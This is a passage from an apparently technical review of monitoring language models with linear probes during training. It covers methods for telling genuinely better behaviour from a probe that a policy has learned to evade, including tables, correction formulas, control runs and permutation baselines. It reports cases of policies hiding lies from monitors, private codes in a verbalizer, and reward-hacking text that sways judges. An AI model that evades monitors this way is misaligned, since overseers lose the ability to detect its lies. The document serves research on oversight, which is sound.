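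A false word that the reconstruction depends on might be a private code, or it might carry a clue that any reader could use. To distinguish these, Dingeto swapped in a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. Where codes had appeared, the original reconstructor had depended on 53 to 89% of the false claims, but the new one depended on only 8 to 23%. It still relied on the true claims, so it wasn't simply a worse reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave similar results.

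Codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary models and in none of the five with RECAP models. In the RECAP runs, the verbalizer described the designated content almost perfectly. The benefit was smaller on Pythia-160M, even though fresh probes could read the same content well. There, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were true, compared with 6% for the control.

### Why a head can't audit itself

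RECAP's heads have less room for a private code because they read activations directly and have to match outside targets. Their loss can still be misleading. In a run with 512 words and an unbalanced loss, the heads reached a low loss while newly trained probes could read nothing. Most of the words were rare, and the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time, which is correct 99% of the time for a word that occurs in 1% of passages. Balancing the loss fixed this problem, which the training loss alone wouldn't have revealed.

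Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was misleading in the opposite direction, because it made information look gone when it wasn't. A classifier that trains alongside a network can make a property look either more or less readable than it is, so its own accuracy should never be used as the measure of readability. Dingeto took every readability figure from separate probes, fitted after training and tested on held-out text.

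### When readability helps the task

Keeping a property readable doesn't always hurt performance. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) added a linear probe's error to the loss of a small recurrent network that predicts what happens next in Flappy Bird. The network observed only distances to nearby obstacles, and the probe had to recover the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the network's internal state.

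The network's predictions improved as the weight on the probe's error rose from 0 to 64, with 20 seeds at each setting. At a weight of 64, a network predicted about as well as one twice its size without the probe. Training was also more stable with the probe. Among the larger networks, 62.5% of those with the probe reached 500 passes through the data without diverging, compared with 10% of those without it.

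Zahorodnii also reports less drift, but uses the word to mean prediction errors rather than changes in activations between checkpoints. After a certain point, the network stopped receiving observations and had to predict each step from its own previous prediction, so its errors accumulated. They grew more slowly in networks trained with the probe while the bird was flying between pipes, but not while it was passing through them.

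The probe probably helped because the bird's position and speed are useful for predicting the next observation. The words on Dingeto's lists may have been less useful to Pythia, which would explain why keeping them readable slightly hurt performance instead.

If a task requires a model to track something, that information can become readable without a probe in the loss. *Monitorability as a training objective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small transformers that move around a grid without seeing their own position. Training them to predict further ahead let a fresh linear probe decode their position with an accuracy of about 0.95, up from about 0.71. A strong non-linear probe couldn't recover the position from the ordinary models either, so the extra training had added information, not just rearranged it. The post warns that this result is not evidence about deception or hidden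 goals, which a model may have an incentive not to represent.

### Stored information that the model may not use

RECAP helped only with the words on its list. Dingeto tested whether fresh probes could catch false words in the verbalizer's descriptions when an adversary chose the words to get the best reconstruction score. For listed words, the probes separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model and 0.51 on the control. For unlisted words, the figures were 0.55 and 0.59. A developer therefore has to name a property before training to get the benefit, and an overseer may not know in advance which properties to name.

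Even a named property may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature just because a probe can decode it. One test is to remove the feature's direction from the activations and see whether the model's performance changes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants, which can represent an applicant's gender without using it in its decision. As noted earlier, Pythia seems to have made almost no use of the content that RECAP kept readable.

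An unused copy could still support a monitor if it stayed accurate, but only the head loss keeps it accurate, and only on texts like the labeled ones. If the model used the same information to produce its output, errors in it would also affect the task, so training on the task would help correct them. With a separate copy, the model's lies could depend on activations that the head never reads.

One response is to make the model's output depend on the readable representation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from Guide Labs, describes an architecture in which every output is a linear function of concept activations. The loss combines language modelling with the prediction of labelled concepts. The model also has unlabelled concepts, and a further loss term discourages them from duplicating the labelled ones. Guide Labs reports that the method works across three orders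 of magnitude of compute, so research on built-in readability isn't limited to very small models. However, the unlabelled concepts can still carry information that nobody has named.

### Attempts in reinforcement learning

RECAP has been used in continued pretraining and training from scratch, but not in reinforcement learning. Zahorodnii's network learned from recorded games without using the rewards. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a head that predicts the true state of the environment, but in small recurrent agents rather than language models. The head added almost nothing on easy tasks, where the agents already learned the state from reward. It helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker learning algorithm.

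The closest case with language models is a method for training a model to judge its own answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and a program that checks the answers. They added a squared error to the loss:

(s − r)²

Here r is the checker's verdict, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score s comes from the probability that the model assigns to one reserved token right after its answer. The model's output layer computes this probability from the last activation, so the score works much like a linear head. For a correct answer, training raises the probability to only about two in a million, so the text is almost unaffected.

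On Qwen2.5-7B, using the score to judge the model's answers gave an F1 of about 80%, where F1 combines accuracy on correct answers with accuracy on wrong ones. A model trained with GRPO alone reached 49% when asked to judge its answers in words. Average accuracy on the problems rose from 41.8 to 42.7%. In their main version, Yang and colleagues also used the score as a small part of the reward, which brings back an incentive to produce answers that score well. Removing it from the reward barely changed the F1, so the shared loss was enough to make correctness readable. In a separate experiment on general reasoning, the F1 was only 65 to 70%, which they attribute partly to a less reliable checker.

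Other work changes activations or written reasoning without a probe-like target. *Right Makes Might* (2026) adds a loss to reinforcement learning to make a model's activations more similar across its correct answers, without training a head to predict an outside label. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains a model to keep information about its output in its written reasoning so that monitors can read it.

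Nobody seems to have tried RECAP-style heads for a safety property during reinforcement learning of a language model. Correctness in mathematics is a convenient target because a program can label every answer as the policy produces it. Labels for dishonesty would be as scarce for training the heads as for refitting a probe, and the heads might not keep the policy's own lies readable.

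## Telling a failing probe from better behaviour

However a developer uses a probe in training, if it starts flagging fewer outputs, the policy may have stopped lying, or it may lie as often as before while the probe misses more of the lies. Telling these apart requires measurements that don't depend on the probe's current scores.

### What the flag rate depends on

The flag rate combines the policy's behaviour with the probe's error rates:

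flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Prevalence is the share of outputs that have the property the probe is meant to detect. If the prevalence of lying in a policy's outputs is 30%, and a probe flags 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers, the flag rate is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305.

After training, the flag rate is 0.12. If the probe's error rates haven't changed, the policy now lies in 8% of its outputs. If the policy lies as often as before and the false-positive rate is still 0.05, the probe now catches only 28% of the lies. A combination of fewer lies and a weaker probe could also produce this flag rate, for example if the policy lies in 15% of its outputs and the probe catches 52% of those lies.

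| | Better behaviour | Failing probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Flag rate | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lies among 200 random outputs | About 16 | About 60 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are lies | 62% | 71% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are lies | 1% | 24% |

Labelling 200 random outputs is enough to distinguish the two cases. The count would be around 16 in one case and 60 in the other, typically varying by about 4 and by 6 or 7 respectively, so the ranges are far apart.

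A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by checking outputs that the probe passed. Among 50 of those, the reviewer would expect to find about 12 lies if the probe has failed, and probably one or none if behaviour has improved. Reviewing only the flagged outputs would not work, because the share of real lies among them is similar in both cases, and slightly higher when the probe is failing.

### Correcting a flag rate for errors

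Solving the formula for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction requires a classifier that flags a larger share of positives than of negatives.

With the error rates from before training, a flag rate of 0.12 gives a corrected prevalence of 0.07 / 0.85, or 0.08. With the failing probe's error rates, it gives 0.07 / 0.23, or 0.30. A developer therefore can't use the correction to tell whether the probe has failed. The correction gives the right prevalence only if the error rates were measured on the current policy.

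In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to mark the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 for Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could give a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Reusing old error rates to compare a policy before and after training could lead to the same mistake, because the two versions are also different models.

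A weak probe also magnifies other errors, because the correction divides by the gap between the probe's true and false positive rates. An error of 0.01 in the measured flag rate shifts the estimated prevalence by 0.012 for the original probe and by 0.043 for the failing one.

If the probe flags nothing, the correction is useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges for agents that carry out transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged no outputs. Without independent human labels, that result put no limit on the true defect rate.

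When the flag rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets such estimates to zero. Doing this during training could hide a useful warning. In the example, even a policy that never lied would have a flag rate of 0.05, so a rate well below that means the error rates have changed.

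As lies become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the probe's flags. If the policy in the example lied 1% of the time, the original probe would flag almost 6% of outputs, and about 85% of those flags would be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation. When one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. So after successful training, changes in the flag rate may mostly come from changes in how the probe scores honest answers.

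Measuring the probe's current error rates requires labelled outputs from the current policy, and a random sample of those is already enough to estimate how common the behaviour is. Correcting for the probe's errors is therefore most useful between rounds of labelling, when a developer has thousands of unlabelled outputs and good reason to think the error rates haven't changed.

### Judging outputs without the probe

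The most direct test is to have a person, a program or a language model read a random sample of outputs and label them without seeing the probe's scores.

The labels give the prevalence of lies, and comparing them with the probe's flags gives the probe's current error rates. With 60 lies in the sample, the estimate of the true-positive rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Judging outputs doesn't explain why a probe misses some of them. The model's activations may have moved, or the policy may be producing lies that the probe could never detect. Judging outputs also fails for properties that don't show in the text, unless the developer has another way to get the labels, as in the MASK honesty benchmark.

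### Running the same texts through old and new checkpoints

A developer can separate changes in the model from changes in what it writes by running the same labelled texts through every checkpoint, as Duan did for routine updates.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses the same design in reinforcement learning, tracking how models represent correctness and cheating as they learn to exploit a reward. At each checkpoint, the model reads the same candidate solutions, and the paper records the model's activations before it answers a question about those solutions. This keeps the probes from merely detecting whichever exploit the model has just learned to write.

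The set needs both harmful and harmless texts. Reporting the true-positive rate at the old threshold alongside the AUROC then shows whether all the scores have shifted together or the ranking has got worse.

A stable result covers only the kinds of text in the set, and honesty labels can go out of date during training.

### Fresh probes

A fresh probe, fitted to the current model on some of the labelled texts and tested on the rest, shows whether the property is still readable. If the fresh probe does well and the old one does badly, the old probe is stale. If both do badly, either probes of that kind can no longer read the property or the fresh probe had too little data.

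Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint, using public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it learned to write code through GRPO. Their prompts assigned tasks to several names, and the probe had to identify the task assigned to one of them. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe ended at 0.792.

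Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this doesn't show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information. A refitted probe may do worse because it has too few examples for a harder fit, for instance, or better because it uses a new cue that the old probe never used.

Fresh probes also don't measure behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they worked about equally well on models that remained harmful and on models that had improved. If a fresh probe works well, oversight is still possible, but the developer has to judge the outputs to find out whether the policy is still harmful.

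### Held-out probes

A developer can also fit some probes before training and keep them out of the reward. If the probe used in training loses much more accuracy than these held-out probes, pressure from its score is a likely cause. If they all lose about the same amount, ordinary drift is more likely.

The comparison is imperfect because evading one probe partly evades others. If training moves the activations of harmful texts directly against the training probe's direction, the score of a held-out probe of the same length falls by cos θ times as much as the training probe's score, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Wehner and Fritz measured an average cosine of 0.25 between their probes, at which the held-out score would fall a quarter as far.

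Held-out probes can also miss the same things as the training probe, and they become less independent if developers keep consulting them. A developer who trains 20 policies and releases the one with the lowest held-out scores is optimizing against those probes, even though they were never part of the reward.

### Old and new texts on old and new models

Running old texts through the new model misses changes that affect only new kinds of output. Judging the new outputs finds these failures but doesn't explain them. To address both problems, the developer collects lies from the policy before and after training, runs all of them through both versions of the model, and applies the original probe each time. The results form a two-by-two table, with the source of the lies on one axis and the version of the model on the other.

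In this invented example, each cell gives the share of lies that the probe detects:

| | Read by the old model | Read by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the old model wrote | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Lies that the new model wrote | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The first row shows little damage, so a developer who looked only at that row would keep the probe. In the first column, the detection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60 although the model reading the text hasn't changed, so the policy has learned to write lies that are harder to detect. In the second row, the rate falls again, from 0.60 to 0.28, because the new model represents those lies differently.

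The fall can't be divided cleanly between text and model, because changing the model causes a drop of 0.05 on the old texts but 0.32 on the new ones. Reporting all four numbers is better than giving a single percentage for each cause. A second table, for honest answers, would show how the false-positive rate has changed.

Most published studies have filled in only one row each. Duan filled in the first row, as did Fel and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues filled in the second. We therefore don't know whether Wong and colleagues' trained models would also have given lower scores to old examples of cheating.

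The test requires labels for the new outputs and the old model's weights. The old model also has to read text that it would rarely have written, so a low score may reflect an unfamiliar style more than a well-disguised lie. The table shows where detection fails, but not whether including the probe in the reward caused the failure.

### A control run without the probe

The developer can check whether the reward caused the change by training again from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but without the probe's score in the reward, and then running the same tests on both trained models. If the probe's AUROC on fixed texts falls from 0.98 to 0.90 with the score in the reward and to 0.91 without it, ordinary drift explains nearly all of the drop. Results vary between runs, so each version needs several seeds.

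Removing the probe can also change behaviour, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the control policy learns to cheat on every problem and the penalised one doesn't, their activations may differ because of the cheating, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on the representation.

A better control penalises the same behaviour using labels that don't come from a probe. The penalty still discourages cheating, but the policy can't avoid it by changing only its activations. Wong and colleagues included runs with penalties based on the true labels, but used them to compare how well different monitors suppress cheating. This control requires true labels, so it can validate a method on test problems but not where developers most need probes. A probe on a frozen reader is a possible substitute, as in Fel and colleagues' number puzzle.

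### Three kinds of probe after preference training

Wehner and Fritz compared training, held-out and retrained probes in one experiment. They used Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the chat version rarely wrote anything toxic. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset.

For each of 10,000 prompts, the model generated five responses. A scorer picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. The scorer was one probe, the average of ten probes, or a text classifier based on RoBERTa. Two held-out probes were trained on separate data before DPO, and two retrained probes on the final model's activations.

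| Scorer | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity had been 0.23 before training, so all three scorers reduced it, and the text classifier reduced it most. The training probes still ranked toxic outputs well above harmless ones, which suggests that the policy hadn't lowered its scores by evading the probes.

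The run in the first row ended with the least accurate probes, even though no probe influenced its training. A fall in accuracy is therefore not proof of evasion. Many readers would have seen clear evasion in the same numbers if a probe had been part of the training signal.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This is plausible, but the experiment allows other explanations. The same RoBERTa classifier labelled the probes' training data, measured toxicity at the end and, in the first row, chose the preferred responses. If the policy learned to write toxic text that this classifier labels "harmless", a probe that correctly gave that text high scores would have a lower AUROC.

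The retrained probes in that row also did worse than the held-out ones, 0.770 against 0.866. With enough data, a probe fitted to the current model should do at least as well as one fitted to an earlier model. The gap may be partly due to a shortage of toxic examples, since 500 outputs at a toxicity rate of 0.11 would contain only about 55. But that can't explain all of it. At the second row's rate of 0.14, 500 outputs would contain only about 70, and the retrained probes there reached 0.926.

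The differences could also be noise. If each AUROC came from 100 outputs, with 11 toxic ones in the first row and 14 in the second, the standard errors would be about 0.09 and 0.05. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 would then be about 1.6 standard errors. Wehner and Fritz ran one seed per setting and describe their results as noisy. They also say they can't tell whether the model had stopped its toxic reasoning or kept it while writing harmless text.

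### When few positives remain

Successful training leaves fewer examples of the unwanted behaviour to test the probe on. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90, tested on 200 outputs, the standard error is about 0.03 if 60 of them are positive, 0.05 if 16 are, and 0.09 if only 5 are. With 5 positives, an observed AUROC of 0.75 would be weak evidence that the probe was failing.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows how little such scores can mean. The study tested whether activations in Polish language models predict wrong answers about 42 famous athletes. By one standard, the largest model got only five athletes wrong. A probe separated these from the other 37 with an AUROC of 0.805, but the same procedure reached 0.870 on shuffled labels. Brzezinka treated comparisons with fewer than eight examples in either class as too small to interpret.

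If 200 random outputs contain no positives, the prevalence is probably below about 1.5%. The developer still needs positives to test whether the probe detects the behaviour, so they have to come from elsewhere. The developer can use labelled texts from before training, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, or outputs from earlier checkpoints in the same run, which may include newer tactics.

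To reduce labelling, the developer can label many high-scoring outputs and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight each group by its share of all outputs. Each lie in the random sample then represents many outputs, so one more lie can change the estimate a lot.

### Picking the best layer

An audit often fits a fresh probe at every layer and reports the best score. This overstates the probe's performance, because the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because the layer was chosen using the test data.

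Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias. A permutation baseline shows how high the score could go by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) sets out the procedure for pairs of true and false statements, and an audit of a trained policy can follow the same steps:

1. Run the whole audit, including the choice of layer, and record the best AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that they no longer have anything to do with the activations.
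3. Run the whole audit again, choosing the best layer afresh, and record its AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the real result with the shuffled ones.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

With 200 shuffles and no shuffled run as good as the real one, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

In a small audit, a probe can reach an AUROC well above 0.5 by chance. With 84 examples, 5% of Brzezinka's shuffled runs exceeded 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A single shuffle had given only 0.62 to 0.64, so one shuffled run is not an adequate baseline. If a fresh probe scored 0.72 in an audit of that size, the result would be no evidence that the property was still readable.

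Scanning layers can also hide a failure. If the monitor reads layer 19 and the audit reports only the best-scoring layer after training, the audit may detect the property at layer 25 even though the monitor has stopped working. The developer needs both the score at the monitor's layer and the best score across all layers.

A probe that scores far below chance can still show that a model encodes the information, because reversing the probe's answers makes it accurate. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied whether language models still encode memorised passages after training meant to remove them. In some of their models, a newly fitted probe got almost every label wrong on passages it hadn't seen, so its low accuracy was not evidence that the passages had been erased.

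They therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. Taking the higher value raises the score that chance can reach, and so does picking the best layer. For one statistic that used both, 5% of shuffled runs exceeded 0.929.

### When a fresh probe finds the concept in harmless text

A fresh probe can beat the permutation baseline without detecting the intended property. Collections of harmful and harmless texts usually differ in vocabulary, length and source, and a probe can use any of these differences. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for breaches of regulations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 on one benchmark, but a model that used only which words occurred reached 0.896, and a random direction at the best layer reached 0.71.

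Shuffling the labels doesn't expose this problem, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the vocabulary. Rupa and Andy added a second baseline that does expose it. Their main probe separated memorised passages from unmemorised paraphrases. For this baseline, they fitted probes to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In the middle layers, these probes were right about 70% of the time on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B, so the main probe's accuracy was evidence of memorisation only above those levels.

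An auditor of a trained policy could build a similar baseline from two sets of harmless texts that differ in topic and style about as much as the harmful and harmless sets do. If a fresh probe separates these two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, an AUROC of 0.90 for separating harmful from harmless texts is much less impressive.

A probe can also detect a harmful concept in a policy that is behaving well. A policy that refuses to write malware still has to represent the request as harmful, and a newly trained probe may give its refusal a high score, so a readable concept isn't by itself evidence of bad behaviour. In Brzezinka's models, probes could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. But the number of famous athletes described fully correctly rose from 0 of 42 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest, and the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses.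 The probes' accuracy therefore didn't indicate how much the models' performance differed, or that they would answer questions about invented athletes.

To check for this, the developer can run the probe on harmless outputs about the same subjects, such as refusals, warnings and news reports. If the probe flags many of them, it is detecting the topic. Its flag rate could then stay high even after the policy's behaviour improves, and training against the probe could teach the policy to avoid the topic altogether.

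### When the judge has the same blind spot

Every test that uses labels relies on the judge's accuracy. If the judge and the probe miss the same lies, the labelled prevalence of lying and the probe's flag rate both fall, which looks like better behaviour.

Wong and colleagues found evidence that this can happen between language-model judges. In three runs, they trained the policy against one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30 to 34%. In runs with the judge's penalty, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and accuracy was slightly lower on answers with such explanations. The change in the policy's text affected every judge that was swayed by explanations. Wong and colleagues discovered this only because they could run the real tests.

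Probes and text classifiers can also fail together. Sadhu and colleagues describe a case in which a company kept personal data for 400 days although the rule required deletion within 90. A deployed classifier flagged the violation, but it still flagged the case when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. None of the probes or classifiers they tested depended on the rule. One classifier cited the correct clause more than 90% of the time but barely changed its verdicts when the researchers made that clause permissive. Agreement between such a probe and classifier would not have shown that either was right.

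A developer could test a judge by changing the fact that should decide its verdict, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. If the judge labels honesty, the developer could show it the same answer with two different records of what the model had been told. The developer can also mix known lies, including some from the current policy, into the outputs that the judge labels, and count how many it catches.

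It also helps to choose a judge that works differently from the probe. Sadhu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, which affected all the fast detectors. A program that checks results is even better, where one exists. Limited human time is best spent on cases where the probe and the judge disagree. Reviewers also need a random sample of cases that both label harmless, to find lies that both miss.

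### From test results to explanations

The table assumes that the flag rate has fallen during training. "Fixed texts" are labelled texts from before training, and "new outputs" are labelled outputs of the current policy.

| Pattern of results | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Few positives among random new outputs; the old probe still works on fixed texts | Better behaviour | Test the judge with known positives |
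| Prevalence unchanged; the old probe ranks fixed texts as well as before, but all scores are lower | A shift relative to the threshold | Set a new threshold and measure both error rates on new outputs |
| Old probe worse on fixed texts, fresh probe good; the control run shows the same loss | Ordinary drift | Refit the probe and test it on new outputs |
| Old probe worse on fixed texts, fresh probe good; the control run shows little loss | Pressure from the probe's score | Compare with held-out probes and with a control that penalises true labels |
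| Old probe works on fixed texts but misses positives among new outputs, whichever model reads them | The policy writes kinds of text that the probe never learned | Label new outputs and add them to the probe's training data |
| Old probe works on fixed texts; new positives score lower on the new model than on the old one | A change in how the model represents its new kinds of output | Fit a fresh probe on new outputs and repeat the comparison in a control run |
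| Fresh probes on fixed texts do no better than the permutation baseline | Probes of this kind can no longer read the property, or the audit is too small | Add examples, try non-linear probes and test earlier checkpoints |
| Flag rate well below the old false-positive rate | The probe's error rates have changed | Run harmless fixed texts through the current model |
| Judge finds no positives; the old probe still flags many outputs | The probe detects the topic, or the judge misses the behaviour | Have people label flagged and unflagged outputs |
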